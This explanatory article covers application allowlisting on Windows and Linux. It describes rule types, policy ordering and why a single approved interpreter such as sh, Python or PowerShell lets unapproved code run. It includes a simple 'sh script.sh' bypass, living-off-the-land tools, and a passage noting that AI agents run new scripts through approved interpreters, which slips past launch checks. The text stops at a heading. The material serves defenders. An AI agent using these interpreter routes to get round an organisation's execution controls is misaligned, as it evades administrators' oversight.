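# Application allowlisting and its bypass through trusted interpreters

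## What application allowlisting is and where interpreters fit

Application allowlisting is a security control that lets only approved programs run on a computer. An administrator lists the permitted software or writes rules that describe it, and the operating system checks each program against the list or rules before starting it. Organisations use the control mostly on machines they manage centrally, such as office laptops, servers and public kiosks. It is also called application control or, in older texts, whitelisting. Windows has two built-in versions, the older AppLocker and App Control for Business. Microsoft's *Application and driver control* gives the latter's former name as Windows Defender Application Control.

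The standard definition comes from *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for federal agencies. The guide defines an allowlist as a list of applications and application components, such as libraries and configuration files, that are authorised to be present or active on a machine according to a well-defined baseline. According to the guide, the purpose is to stop malware and other unauthorised software from executing. Such software includes programs that employees install without meaning any harm, such as an unlicensed program that creates a legal problem for the organisation, or an old one with a known security hole that gives attackers a way in.

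Application allowlisting follows a rule called default deny, under which the computer blocks whatever the policy does not explicitly permit. Antivirus software traditionally does the opposite, looking for known bad files and allowing everything else. An allowlist therefore blocks a file that nobody has seen before, while a scanner lets it through because it matches no known bad file. Sedgewick and colleagues thought this difference decisive because attackers increasingly wrote malware for a single target, so no scanner could have a sample in advance. The difference is somewhat less sharp in practice, since antivirus products also judge programs by their behaviour. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* recommends running both.

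Default deny also blocks good software that isn't on the list. A program that received a security patch this morning may no longer match its entry. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organisation will need dedicated staff to keep the list current, and they consider the control generally infeasible on home and small-office machines that aren't centrally managed. They also describe less strict settings. Audit mode records what runs and blocks nothing, another setting asks the user to accept or reject each unknown file, and a third blocks only files on a list of bad ones. Vendors may sell any of these settings as allowlisting, but a machine is under default deny only when the product blocks everything that isn't on the list.

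Sources differ on how fully allowlisting covers scripts. The Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian government's cyber security agency, describes application control as ensuring, "when implemented robustly", that only approved applications can execute, and it counts scripts among them, along with executables, software libraries, installers and drivers. The NIST guide is more cautious. It states that most products can monitor scripts to some degree, but some can only permit or block a whole class of them, such as all JavaScript. A footnote adds that a product of this kind is generally blocking the program that runs the scripting language, not the scripts themselves. Most of the trouble with allowlisting follows from that fact, because of how a computer starts a program.

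### What happens when a program starts

A program on a disk is an inert file. On Linux, it starts when a running process, typically the user's command shell, names the file in a request called execve to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel first checks that the user has execute permission on the file and that the administrator has not blocked execution from the drive it is on. If the file passes, the kernel replaces the calling process's current program with the new one and gives it fresh memory.

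The process keeps the same process ID and, ordinarily, the same user's permissions. Linux man-pages' *execve* (2026) describes one well-known exception, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the permissions of the file's owner. On Windows, starting a program creates a new process, which, according to Microsoft, has the same level of access to data as the user who runs it. So by default, any code that runs can read, delete or send away anything the user could.

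The launch check is the operating system's decision on whether a program or library that is about to load may run. It happens after someone has named the file and before the file's first instruction executes. Microsoft's *AppLocker architecture and components* describes the sequence on Windows. When a user runs an application, Windows creates the process, and AppLocker calls a component that determines attributes of the main executable file, such as the publisher's signature. AppLocker writes those attributes into the process's token, the record Windows keeps of a process's identity and rights, and evaluates the policy against them. It repeats the evaluation whenever a process loads a DLL, a library of code shared between programs. If the library fails the check, Windows stops the process.

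Linux has several comparable systems, including Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a kernel component meant for devices with a fixed job, such as a firewall in a data centre. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, the kernel runs the check automatically on execve and whenever a running program asks to load more executable code into its memory. Compiled programs therefore need no code of their own to support the check.

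All these checks examine a file as it loads, and they do not run again until something else loads. They do not monitor which documents the running program opens or which network addresses it contacts. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most products check only files in storage and do not ensure that the copy in memory stays unaltered.

### Compiled programs, scripts and one harmless example

This arrangement works well enough for a compiled program. The compiler has already translated the source code into processor instructions, and the file contains those instructions, so approving the file also approves the code.

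Unlike a compiled program, a script is a text file that the processor cannot execute directly. Another program, called an interpreter, has to read the text and carry out its instructions. Examples include Python, PowerShell, Bash and sh, the standard command shell on Unix-like systems. The interpreter is usually a compiled program itself, with its own file on the disk and its own entry on the allowlist.

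Linux lets a user run a script like a program if the file has execute permission and its first line names an interpreter. The kernel reads that line, starts the interpreter and passes it the script's path. The user can also start the interpreter directly.

Suppose a user writes a short file called script.sh that prints today's date, and gives it execute permission. The machine's policy approves sh and the rest of the operating system, but nothing in the user's own folder. The user types `./script.sh`, which means "run the file script.sh in this folder". The request to the kernel names script.sh, so the launch check evaluates that file, finds no rule that permits it, and blocks it.

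The user then types `sh script.sh`. The file named in the request is now sh, which the policy permits, so sh starts. It receives the name script.sh only as a text argument. The shell opens script.sh for reading, as a text editor would, and runs its lines in order, printing the date. The code that the policy had just blocked has now run under the same account.

The copy of sh is genuine and unaltered, and the launch check correctly recognised it as approved. But the check controls which files load as programs, while the administrator presumably wanted to control which code runs on the machine. The two are equivalent for compiled software, but an interpreter can run code from a file that never loads as a program. The Linux kernel documentation describes this limitation in almost the same terms. A script passed to an interpreter is never evaluated as executable code, because the kernel handles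 it as a text file that a program is reading.

Mickaël Salaün, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Linux kernel, used this pair of commands to sum up what he called a "remaining major gap" in Linux access control. *Closing the script execution control gap* (Salaün, 2024) explains that the kernel can only control access to resources it manages, while the programs that execute scripts have no information about the system's security policy. Linux has since gained a way for an interpreter to check with the kernel before running a script, and some interpreters on Windows make a similar check with AppLocker. In both cases the interpreter has to request the check, so one whose developers never added the request will run the script as before.

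Some interpreters are much more dangerous to approve than others, depending on what the code inside them can reach. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* contrasts Python on a server with the JavaScript engine in a web browser. A Python script can use any system function and open any file, within the limits of its account. The browser's engine constantly runs unapproved code from strangers, but it should already be inside a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network addresses and system functions a process can reach, so the code should not be able to harm the rest of the machine.

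### Living off the land

The wider practice of using a machine's own software against it is called "living off the land". A living-off-the-land binary, or LOLBin, is a legitimate program already on a system, usually digitally signed by its maker, that an attacker uses for purposes its maker did not intend. ("Binary" is jargon for a compiled program file.) The LOLBAS Project, a community catalogue of such programs on Windows, credits the phrase to Christopher Campbell and Matthew Graeber, who used it as the title of a talk at the DerbyCon security conference in September 2013. Philip Goh later proposed "LOLBins" in a Twitter discussion, and 69 per cent of voters in an online poll agreed.

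In their conference talk *Living Off the Land*, Campbell and Graeber (2013) addressed penetration testers, people whom an organisation hires to break into its own systems. They complained in the abstract that intrusion prevention, allowlisting and antivirus products "are all looking for your tools", and proposed bringing none. Windows already came with PowerShell and other administrative programs, and they said a tester could use these to get around allowlisting, record keystrokes and move on to other machines "all without introducing a single binary". The abstract is an advertisement for the talk and proves little about how often this works, but the logic holds, since a control that inspects newly arriving program files has nothing to inspect if none arrive.

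The practice is much older than its name. Cisco Talos' *Hunting for LoLBins* gives an example from the mid-1980s in which someone wrote the machine instructions for rebooting a PC as plain text and fed them to the debugger that shipped with DOS, which turned the text into working code. Like sh in the date example, the debugger was a trusted program that accepted code as input.

LOLBins and interpreters overlap only partly. The Center for Internet Security's *Living off the Land* lists PowerShell among the programs that attackers commonly exploit, along with a C# compiler and bitsadmin, which transfers files. A program that only fetches files does not by itself defeat an allowlist, because whatever it fetches still has to pass the launch check. Programs that run the code they receive do defeat it, and Windows comes with a number of them. Red Canary's *Guide to mastering app control* points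 out that an organisation running Windows has little practical choice but to allow code signed by Microsoft, which also allows the LOLBins.

### Who the attacker is

Allowlisting defends against someone who can already act on the machine as an ordinary user and wants to run unapproved code. This may be an outsider who stole a password or took over an employee's account through a malicious attachment. It may also be an employee who wants to install unapproved software.

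Allowlisting depends on users not having administrator rights, because an administrator could rewrite the policy or switch off the check. In one model case from Sedgewick and colleagues, the user has a laptop with all the approved software already installed and lacks the privileges to add more or disable the control. *Application Whitelisting Trifold*, a fact sheet from the US National Security Agency, adds that users must not be able to modify the files that are allowed to run. Otherwise, they might overwrite an approved program with one of their own, and a rule that checked only the file's name or location would let it run.

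Designers differ on which attackers they try to stop. The developers of IPE include people with physical access to the hardware, but exclude authorised developers who turn malicious and attacks on the kernel itself. The Linux kernel documentation distinguishes trustworthy users, who might run a malicious script unintentionally, from users the system does not trust at all. A check that prevents accidents may do very little against someone looking for a way around it, because workarounds such as `sh script.sh` are easy to find.

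Running unapproved code doesn't by itself give this attacker new permissions, but it lets them do more with the ones they have. An attacker limited to approved office software can still open the user's documents and email them out by hand. With their own code, they can search every file on the machine in minutes, or try known security holes one after another until they gain administrator rights. Allowlisting restricts which programs can run but doesn't change the account's permissions, so if an approved interpreter runs the attacker's code, those permissions are the only limit left.

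An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it issue commands and write and run code. Its normal work looks much like what this threat model treats as an attack. It acts under a user's account, writes a new script and runs it with an approved interpreter, often Python. Nobody could have put that script on an allowlist beforehand, and the launch check evaluates only the interpreter, which is the same each time.

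## How an allowlist recognises a program

An allowlist rule has to identify a program by something the operating system can check just before the program starts. The usual choices are the file's location, name, size, digital signature, or hash (a number computed from its contents). Strict rules tend to block software that the organisation approved, typically after an update, while loose rules tend to admit files that nobody approved. Administrators spend much of their effort deciding how strict to make the rules.

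### Path, name and size

A path rule allows everything in a particular folder, such as Program Files, where most Windows software is installed. It checks a file's location, not its contents. It needs very little maintenance, because a patched program normally stays in the same folder. Its security depends on who can write to that folder. If ordinary users can, they or malware running under their accounts can copy an unapproved program there and run it. Sedgewick and colleagues call the path a very weak attribute by itself, but a stronger one where only administrators can add or change files.

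Folder rules are easy to get wrong because they usually cover subfolders too. The Windows folder contains several subfolders that ordinary users can write to, including one for temporary files. The Australian Signals Directorate's sample AppLocker rules allow the Windows folder, with five exceptions inside it for executables and eleven for scripts.

According to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, App Control checks the folder's permissions when a program is about to run, and by default it applies a path rule only if nobody except an administrator can write to that folder. It recognises administrators from a fixed list of account types, so safe folders may fail the check if an organisation has its own custom administrator accounts. Administrators can switch the check off, but they then have to write their path rules very carefully.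 Microsoft's example is a rule with wildcards in the middle of the path, which matches both a software-deployment folder inside Windows and a folder of the same name that somebody has created under Downloads.

A file's name is even weaker evidence than its location, since anyone who can save a file can choose its name. The Australian Signals Directorate doesn't accept name-based rules as application control. App Control's name rules are slightly stronger because by default they check the original file name that the developer stored inside the file, which doesn't change when the file is renamed on disk. But a malware author can store any name there too, so the stored name is good evidence only when the file also has a valid signature, which covers the name along with the rest of the contents.

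File size is no better. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that attackers can make a malicious file the same size as the harmless one it replaces. Updates also often change a file's size, so a size rule needs much of the upkeep of a hash rule while providing little of its security.

### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single byte gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. A match therefore shows that the file is the one the administrator approved, whatever its name or location.

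Windows uses a variant called the Authenticode hash, which leaves out the parts of a program file that hold its signature. Microsoft explains that a company can therefore re-sign a program, or remove the signature, without invalidating existing hash rules.

Any change to a program file invalidates its recorded hash. If an office suite has several hundred program files and its maker patches it every month, somebody has to record a new set of hashes each time, and any file they miss won't run. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that this can cause trouble for organisations that install patches quickly or automatically. They advise checking a patch's digital signature to confirm that it is genuine before adding its hash to the list.

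Hash rules can also be too permissive. The hash of an outdated version stays on the list until an administrator removes it, so a user can still run that version, with any security holes the patch was meant to close. Organisations often build their first list by scanning a machine and approving everything on it. If the machine has already been used, the scan may approve malware, so Sedgewick and colleagues insist on a freshly built one.

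### Publisher signatures

A publisher rule allows software that a named company has signed. To sign a program, the company computes the file's hash and produces a signature from it with a private key that it keeps secret. It attaches the signature to the file along with a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company. Windows computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key, and checks who issued the certificate. The issuer usually has a certificate from another issuer, and this chain ends at a root certificate that Windows already accepts.

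A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the program is safe or show what it can do. Malware signed with a stolen key also has a valid signature.

Administrators can make these rules broad or narrow. A rule at App Control's "Publisher" level covers everything signed in one company's name under a particular issuer. "SignedVersion" adds a minimum version number, and "FilePublisher" adds a minimum version and the file's original name. AppLocker has a similar range. Microsoft's *Working with AppLocker rules* describes a wizard in which the administrator picks a sample file and gets a rule specifying its publisher, product, file name and version. The administrator can then use a slider to broaden the rule, until it allows every file signed by any publisher.

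Publisher rules need much less upkeep than hashes, because a company normally signs its updates under the same name. The main exception is a rule tied to one exact version, which stops matching at the next release. Even an expiring certificate may not require any work. Several of the certificates Microsoft uses to issue its own signing certificates expire between July 2025 and April 2027. According to Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic* (2025), App Control now automatically extends a rule for one of these certificates to its replacement, whether the rule allows or blocks files, unless an administrator opts out.

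A file with no signature can't match a publisher rule. In 2015, Sedgewick and colleagues thought too many programs were unsigned for an organisation generally to rely on vendors' signatures alone. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* suggests that an organisation can sign its own software with an internal certificate so that publisher rules can match it. Some properly signed files also fail to match, because App Control's signature rules work only with RSA, an older and very common signing method. Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues* recommends a hash or file-attribute rule for programs signed only with elliptic-curve methods.

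Publisher rules can also be too broad. A rule that names only the publisher allows all of its products, including old versions with known security holes. A minimum version number blocks the old versions. To limit which products are allowed, the Australian Signals Directorate requires publisher rules to specify the product name as well as the publisher.

### One program, its update and an in-house tool

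Suppose an accounts department uses a signed office program and a small unsigned tool that a colleague wrote to process invoices. The IT department has installed both in Program Files, where only administrators can write. The administrator tries out three policies, each with a single type of rule:

- The path policy allows everything in Program Files.
- The publisher policy allows everything signed by the company that makes the office program.
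- The hash policy lists the hashes of the current office program and the invoice tool.

A month later, the company releases an update to the office program, signed in the same name and installed in the same folder.

| File | Path policy | Publisher policy | Hash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office program, current version | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Office program, next update | Runs | Runs | Blocked until the administrator adds its hash |
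| Unsigned invoice tool | Runs | Blocked | Runs until someone changes the tool |

The path policy does best here only because the department wants every file in the table. Suppose a user downloads an old version of the office program, with a known security hole, and saves it in their own folder. The path policy blocks it because it's in the wrong place, and the hash policy blocks it because its hash isn't on the list. The publisher policy lets it run because the signature is genuine. If users could write to the folder in Program Files, the path policy would also let them run the old version from there, along with anything else they put in the folder.

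In practice, administrators combine the rule types. Microsoft describes an IT professional whose servers run signed software from a few vendors and one unsigned in-house application that rarely changes. The administrator installs all of it on a reference server and runs a tool that scans the files and writes the policy, using publisher rules for signed files and hash rules for the rest. Vendor updates then require no change to the policy, and the administrator records new hashes only when the in-house application changes. This seems like a sensible compromise, because hash rules need the most upkeep and here they apply only to the software that changes least.

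Allowlisting tools on other operating systems use much the same rules. For Linux, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends fapolicyd, which can allow a file by its path, hash or file type, or because the system's package manager installed it. Santa, an open-source tool for macOS, can allow or block a program by its hash, its signing certificate, its path or the identifier that Apple assigns to its developer.

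### AppLocker

AppLocker, introduced with Windows 7, divides its rules into five collections by file type: executables, scripts, Windows Installer files, packaged apps (the Microsoft Store's format) and DLLs. A rule can identify a file by publisher, path or hash, except in the packaged app collection, which uses only publisher rules because Windows requires packaged apps to be signed. AppLocker identifies executables by their file format and ignores the extension, so a program given a different extension is still subject to the executable rules.

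Default deny applies to each collection separately. Microsoft explains that a collection with no rules allows every file of its type. Once it contains a rule, only files that match an allow rule can run. So a machine may block executables by default while allowing every script to run. Packaged apps are an exception. If the administrator enforces rules for executables but writes none for packaged apps, Windows blocks all packaged apps.

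The DLL collection is off by default, so AppLocker checks libraries only after an administrator turns it on. One reason is speed, because AppLocker has to check each of the many libraries a program may load, though Microsoft says users will usually not notice the delay unless the machine is already short of resources. The administrator also has to make sure that the rules cover every library that approved programs need, or some of those programs may stop working. But a DLL contains compiled code just as a program file does, so when the collection is off, an attacker can run unapproved code by getting an approved program to load a malicious library.

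AppLocker can apply a rule to one user or group, which is useful on shared computers. Its default rules allow everyone to run programs in the Windows and Program Files folders, and allow administrators to run anything in any folder. AppLocker first looks for a matching deny rule, which no other rule can override. If it finds none, it looks for a matching allow rule, and blocks the file if there isn't one.

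This order can cause problems when an administrator wants to block a program for most people but allow a few to use it. Microsoft's example is Registry Editor, which changes low-level Windows settings. If the administrator denies it to everyone, the help desk loses it too, and adding an allow rule for the help desk has no effect. The administrator should instead allow everyone to run the programs in Windows except Registry Editor, and write a second rule allowing the help desk to run it. The exception only leaves Registry Editor out of the first rule, so the second rule can still allow it.

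### App Control for Business

App Control arrived with Windows 10. Microsoft's *Essential Eight application control* recommends it over AppLocker, which no longer gets new features. The guide still suggests adding AppLocker on shared machines where some users shouldn't run a particular program, because an App Control policy applies to everyone who uses the device.

App Control also covers more of the system than AppLocker. AppLocker controls ordinary applications and relies on a background service, while the Windows kernel enforces App Control directly. According to Microsoft's *App Control and virtualization-based protection of code integrity*, an App Control policy takes effect during startup, before almost all other operating system code runs, and can control both ordinary programs and drivers, which run inside the kernel. By default, a policy covers only kernel code, and the administrator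 has to turn on an option called user mode code integrity for it to restrict applications and scripts.

A device can have several policies. A base policy stands on its own, and a supplemental policy adds permissions to one base policy. Microsoft's *Use multiple App Control for Business Policies* gives the rules for combining them. If a device has two base policies, a file has to pass both. If a base policy has supplements, a file passes if the base policy or any of its supplements allows it. A company might use one base policy everywhere and add a supplement with support tools for the help desk's computers. This resembles AppLocker's group rules, but the permission applies to the computer, so anyone who signs in to a help desk machine can use the tools.

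#### Approval by installer or reputation

Instead of writing a rule for every program, an administrator can use a managed installer, a software distribution system whose installations App Control will accept. A typical choice is Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. According to Microsoft, the administrator designates the installer through a special AppLocker rule collection, and Windows monitors that program and any processes it starts. Windows tags the files they write to disk, and App Control lets tagged files run if the policy has the matching option turned on. Sedgewick and colleagues call the same idea a "trusted updater". It's one of the better ways to handle updates, since the system that delivers a patch also approves it.

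The drawback is that whoever controls the distribution system can put anything on the allowlist. The tags are also hard to manage. Microsoft's *Manage approved apps for Windows devices with App Control for Business policy* says that programs installed before the feature was turned on get no tag and need their own rules. Turning the feature off doesn't remove existing tags.

App Control can also allow programs by reputation. If no rule matches a file and no managed installer delivered it, App Control can send the file's hash and signing information to Microsoft's Intelligent Security Graph. This cloud service uses machine learning and data from Windows computers to classify programs as known good, known bad or unknown, and App Control allows only those known to be good. Microsoft suggests this option for organisations where staff choose their own software, because a complete allowlist is very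 hard to write there.

Reputation gives a weaker guarantee than a rule. The service updates its ratings daily, so a file's status can change, and legitimate programs that few people use may not qualify. The option can also allow too much, because App Control extends an installer's good reputation to the files the installer writes. Many installers launch the new application when they finish, and Microsoft says that anything the application writes during that first run is also approved.

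The Australian Signals Directorate says that checking a program's reputation with a cloud service isn't application control. Its requirements call for a set of programs that the organisation itself has approved, and Microsoft accepts that a reputation check doesn't meet them. This seems right, because although the check still blocks unknown files, the organisation has handed approval decisions to a service whose results it can't predict. For home users, a reputation check may be the only realistic choice. Microsoft offers them Smart App Control, a related feature that uses the same cloud intelligence and doesn't require anyone to maintain a list.

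#### The order of evaluation

App Control goes through the rules and these other forms of approval in a fixed order, which Microsoft sets out in five steps. It stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. If a deny rule matches the file, App Control blocks it, even if other rules would allow it.
2. If an allow rule matches, the file runs.
3. If the file has a tag from a managed installer or an earlier reputation check, and the policy accepts that kind of tag, the file runs.
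4. If the policy allows reputation checks, App Control looks the file up, and the file runs if the service considers it safe.
5. Otherwise, App Control blocks the file.

The allowlist checks deny rules first, and they override allow rules. An administrator can therefore allow everything a publisher signs and use a block list to exclude particular programs. The last step is default deny, which blocks any program that no earlier step has allowed.

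#### Protecting the policy itself

If an organisation signs its App Control policy, it can get some protection even against an attacker with administrator rights, who would also need access to the organisation's signing process to change the policy. Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering* explains that if someone tampers with the signed policy, the computer fails to start. This works only on machines with Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the software a computer starts with, and only after the first restart with the signed policy in place.

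Mistakes by legitimate administrators can have the same result. If they forget to specify whose signature can authorise future changes, they can't modify or disable the policy, and the machine may fail to boot. Replacing a signed policy with one that has a lower version number also causes a boot failure. Microsoft advises deploying an unsigned version first, then restarting test machines at least twice with the signed version before deploying it widely.

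An attacker who compromises the kernel is a separate problem, because the kernel enforces the policy. Microsoft recommends pairing App Control with memory integrity, which uses virtualisation to make flaws in kernel code much harder to exploit.

### Audit mode and enforcement

Administrators rarely know everything their organisation runs, so they usually start a new policy in audit mode, which logs what the policy would have blocked. They add rules for the legitimate programs in the log and repeat this until the log shows few unexpected entries. Then they switch to enforcement, and Windows starts blocking whatever the policy doesn't allow.

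Microsoft gives the example of a user who relies on a mixture of Microsoft and open-source programs. The first version of the policy allows only Microsoft programs, so the log shows that enforcement would have blocked the VLC media player and three tools for connecting to other computers or transferring files (PuTTY, WinSCP and FileZilla). The administrator reviews the past seven days of events and writes a supplemental policy for the programs the organisation wants. A week's log will miss a program that somebody uses only once a year, such as one for filing a tax return. The administrator also has to judge each entry, because the log lists malware in the same way as everything else.

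Both Windows products let administrators combine the two modes. AppLocker sets the mode separately for each rule collection, so an organisation can enforce its rules for executables while still auditing scripts. With App Control, an administrator can run a new base policy in audit mode alongside an older, enforced one, and see what the new policy would block while the old one stays in force.

App Control can still affect how code runs in audit mode. Microsoft warns that some script hosts may block code or run it with fewer privileges, and that some protections for applications built on .NET, its programming platform, may always be active.

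Windows enforces any rules in an AppLocker collection even when the collection's mode is "Not configured", unless a policy with higher precedence changes that setting. This can cause problems when an administrator turns on the managed installer through Intune, which adds a dummy rule to the existing AppLocker policy. If a collection was "Not configured" and empty, the dummy rule becomes its only rule, and Windows blocks every other file of the type the collection covers. According to Microsoft, applications may then fail to start, and users may be unable to sign in or boot the machine.

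### Why a publisher rule admits so many tools

Administrators like publisher rules because they take less work than hashes. One rule can cover thousands of files, and it still works after the next update. Administrators quickly learn when rules are too narrow, because employees can't do their jobs and call the help desk, but rules that are too broad have no visible effect until an attacker exploits them. Microsoft recommends publisher rules where possible and hashes for unsigned files.

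The ready-made policies also start out broad. The "Default Windows Mode" template in Microsoft's policy wizard allows Windows, Store apps, Microsoft's office software and certified drivers. "Allow Microsoft Mode" adds every application that Microsoft has signed. Microsoft uses "Allow Microsoft Mode" in its guide to the Essential Eight, the Australian government's set of basic security measures, but leaves the choice of template to the organisation.

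Microsoft signs Word and Excel, but also PowerShell, compilers and the tools that administrators use to manage Windows. The signature identifies the maker and is equally valid on a program that can run arbitrary code and on one that displays photographs. An administrator who writes a rule allowing programs signed by Microsoft because staff need Word therefore also approves PowerShell, probably without thinking about it.

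Adding the product name, as the Australian guidance requires, separates Word from PowerShell but doesn't separate PowerShell from the rest of Windows, because PowerShell's program file has the Windows operating system's product name, as do many ordinary Windows components. To leave PowerShell out, the administrator has to list the permitted Windows programs individually, or allow them all and make an exception or deny rule for each dangerous one. The first option requires a long list that may need changes whenever Windows changes, and the second requires knowing which programs are dangerous.

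In *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition*, Microsoft employee paulberg (2025) names PowerShell, the build tool MSBuild and the script host wscript as legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around App Control, and recommends blocking them unless the business needs them. Many organisations need at least one of them, often because their administrators use PowerShell every day.

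## Why one permitted interpreter undoes the list

The length of an allowlist is a poor guide to how much it restricts. If an administrator deletes every entry except Python, users can still run any Python program they can write or download.

### The argument in symbols

Let *A* be the set of programs that the policy allows, *p* a program that a user tries to start, and *x* its input, which includes any files it opens and any text the user types after its name. What the computer does depends on both *p* and *x*, but the launch check tests only *p*:

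*p* may run with input *x* if and only if *p* ∈ *A*.

An allowlist's decision to let a program run doesn't depend on the program's input. This hardly matters for a calculator program, because no input should make it do anything except arithmetic.

An interpreter is different. A program *u* is a universal interpreter if for every program *q* there is a text *x* such that

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *q*(*y*) for every further input *y*.

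With the right text *x*, *u* behaves as *q*. Python meets this definition. If *q* is a Python program, *x* is its source code. If *q* is a compiled program, *x* can be a Python script that contains *q*'s instructions and imitates the processor. That would be slow, and an attacker would more likely rewrite *q* in Python, but one such text is enough for the argument.

Now suppose *u* is in *A* and *q* is not. The check stops a user from starting *q* directly, but the user can start *u* with the text for *q*, and the computer will do what *q* would have done. This works for any *q*, so the user can run any computation possible with *u*'s permissions, however short *A* is. In the earlier date example, *u* was sh and *x* was the contents of script.sh. A stricter rule wouldn't have helped, because a hash only makes it more certain that *u* is genuine, and we have already assumed that it is.

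The phrase "with *u*'s permissions" matters because universality is only about what an interpreter can compute. To do harm, unapproved code also needs an interpreter that passes its requests on to the operating system, as Python does. A browser's JavaScript engine is just as universal, but its sandbox blocks most access to the operating system.

A program can also be dangerous without being universal. One that does little more than delete the files named in its input can still destroy a user's documents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), part of a report for the US Air Force, treats the threat as a matter of degree. A malicious user with a full programming language has nearly all the tools needed for an attack, while one who can only query a database has far fewer but can still look for flaws by entering nonsensical commands and unexpected values.

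### What the list still prevents

The unapproved code still has only the user's permissions, so it can't read a payroll file that the user can't.

The argument doesn't extend to loading an unapproved driver into the kernel. App Control covers drivers as well as applications, as Microsoft explains, and it checks the driver file itself, no matter which program tries to load it. If *u* runs inside a sandbox, the script is also confined to it and, like any other program, would have to exploit a flaw in the sandbox to escape.

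Any compiled program that a script downloads and tries to start in the ordinary way still has to pass the launch check. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* describes this for batch files, which are simple Windows command scripts. App Control doesn't directly control the batch file, but it does control anything the file tries to run. An attacker whose tools are all compiled programs therefore has to convert or replace them, which takes some effort.

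Some interpreters let a script bypass this protection by putting processor instructions straight into memory, so there is no program file to check. Microsoft's *Security considerations for AppLocker* warns that an allowed application can set flags that make AppLocker skip its rules when the application starts another program or loads a library. Microsoft tells administrators to examine each application thoroughly before allowing it, but this is hard to do when a rule allows everything in Program Files.

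The argument doesn't apply if *A* contains no interpreter and nothing that an attacker can use as one. For example, an allowlist on a ticket machine that runs a single program may be very restrictive.

### Why a scanner can't judge every script

A scanner could check *x* as well, by reading every script and blocking the harmful ones, but no scanner can do this perfectly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, applies to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. It states that no procedure can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

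Suppose a scanner could always determine whether a script would delete the payroll file. We could then take any calculation that touches no files and write a script that performs it and then deletes the payroll file. The script would delete the file if and only if the calculation finishes, so we could scan the script to find out whether the calculation ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the scanner can't exist. The same argument applies to sending an email, or to any other action that somebody might want to forbid.

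The theorem rules out only a scanner that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A scanner can still block every script that it can't prove harmless, which means blocking some harmless ones, or it can let doubtful scripts through and miss some attacks. It can also accept only scripts written in a restricted form that is easier to check. In practice, a script can also download further instructions while it runs, so the scanner may not have the whole program to check.

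Approving particular scripts is still possible, because it doesn't require predicting what they will do. The administrator reviews a script once and records its hash, and the computer then only has to check whether a file matches it. Allowlists already treat compiled programs this way. Word is allowed because an administrator has decided to trust it, although nobody has proved what it will do with every possible document. For scripts, the policy would need a second set, *B*, of approved pairs, and let *u* run *x* only if (*u*, *x*) ∈ *B*.

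The reviewer has to watch for scripts that are themselves interpreters. A maintenance script might read commands from a text file and run them. Once that script is in *B*, anyone who can edit the text file can run what they like, and the original argument applies again with the script in place of *u*.

### The confused deputy and the reference monitor

Long before application allowlisting, security researchers knew of a closely related problem, the "confused deputy", in which somebody tricks a program into misusing its authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose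 the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

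A shell that runs any script it can read is harmless enough on a computer where users may run their own programs anyway. An allowlist makes running code a privilege, and may grant it to sh but not to script.sh. Users can then get around the list by running script.sh through sh, which still runs any script it can read because it was designed without such a rule in mind.

The comparison isn't perfect, since Hardy's compiler could write to a file that the user couldn't, whereas sh normally has no more access to files than the user. As a remedy, Hardy proposed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would use its own token to write to its statistics file and one from the user to write the debugging output. An interpreter that held tokens for only a few files could do less damage, but it would still run unapproved code.

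In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks. They related it to information flow integrity, which is roughly the requirement that untrusted data not influence trusted actions. An ordinary interpreter can hardly meet that requirement for the scripts it runs, because its purpose is to carry out their instructions.

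The other idea is the reference monitor, which the first volume of the Air Force report recommended as the basis for secure computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes it as a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

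Anderson's report represents the permissions as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and entries such as "read" and "execute". In the date example, the shell needed only "read" permission for script.sh, so it never had to request the "execute" permission that the allowlist denied. So when code is interpreted, the launch check does not meet the requirement that the mechanism run on every access.

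According to Anderson, if the check doesn't apply to certain programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and small enough to test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, a system of the time, ran most of its operating system with memory checks suspended. Anderson judged its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions far too many to analyse fully. An interpreter that decides which scripts may run must meet the same requirements, but modern interpreters are also large programs.

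### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

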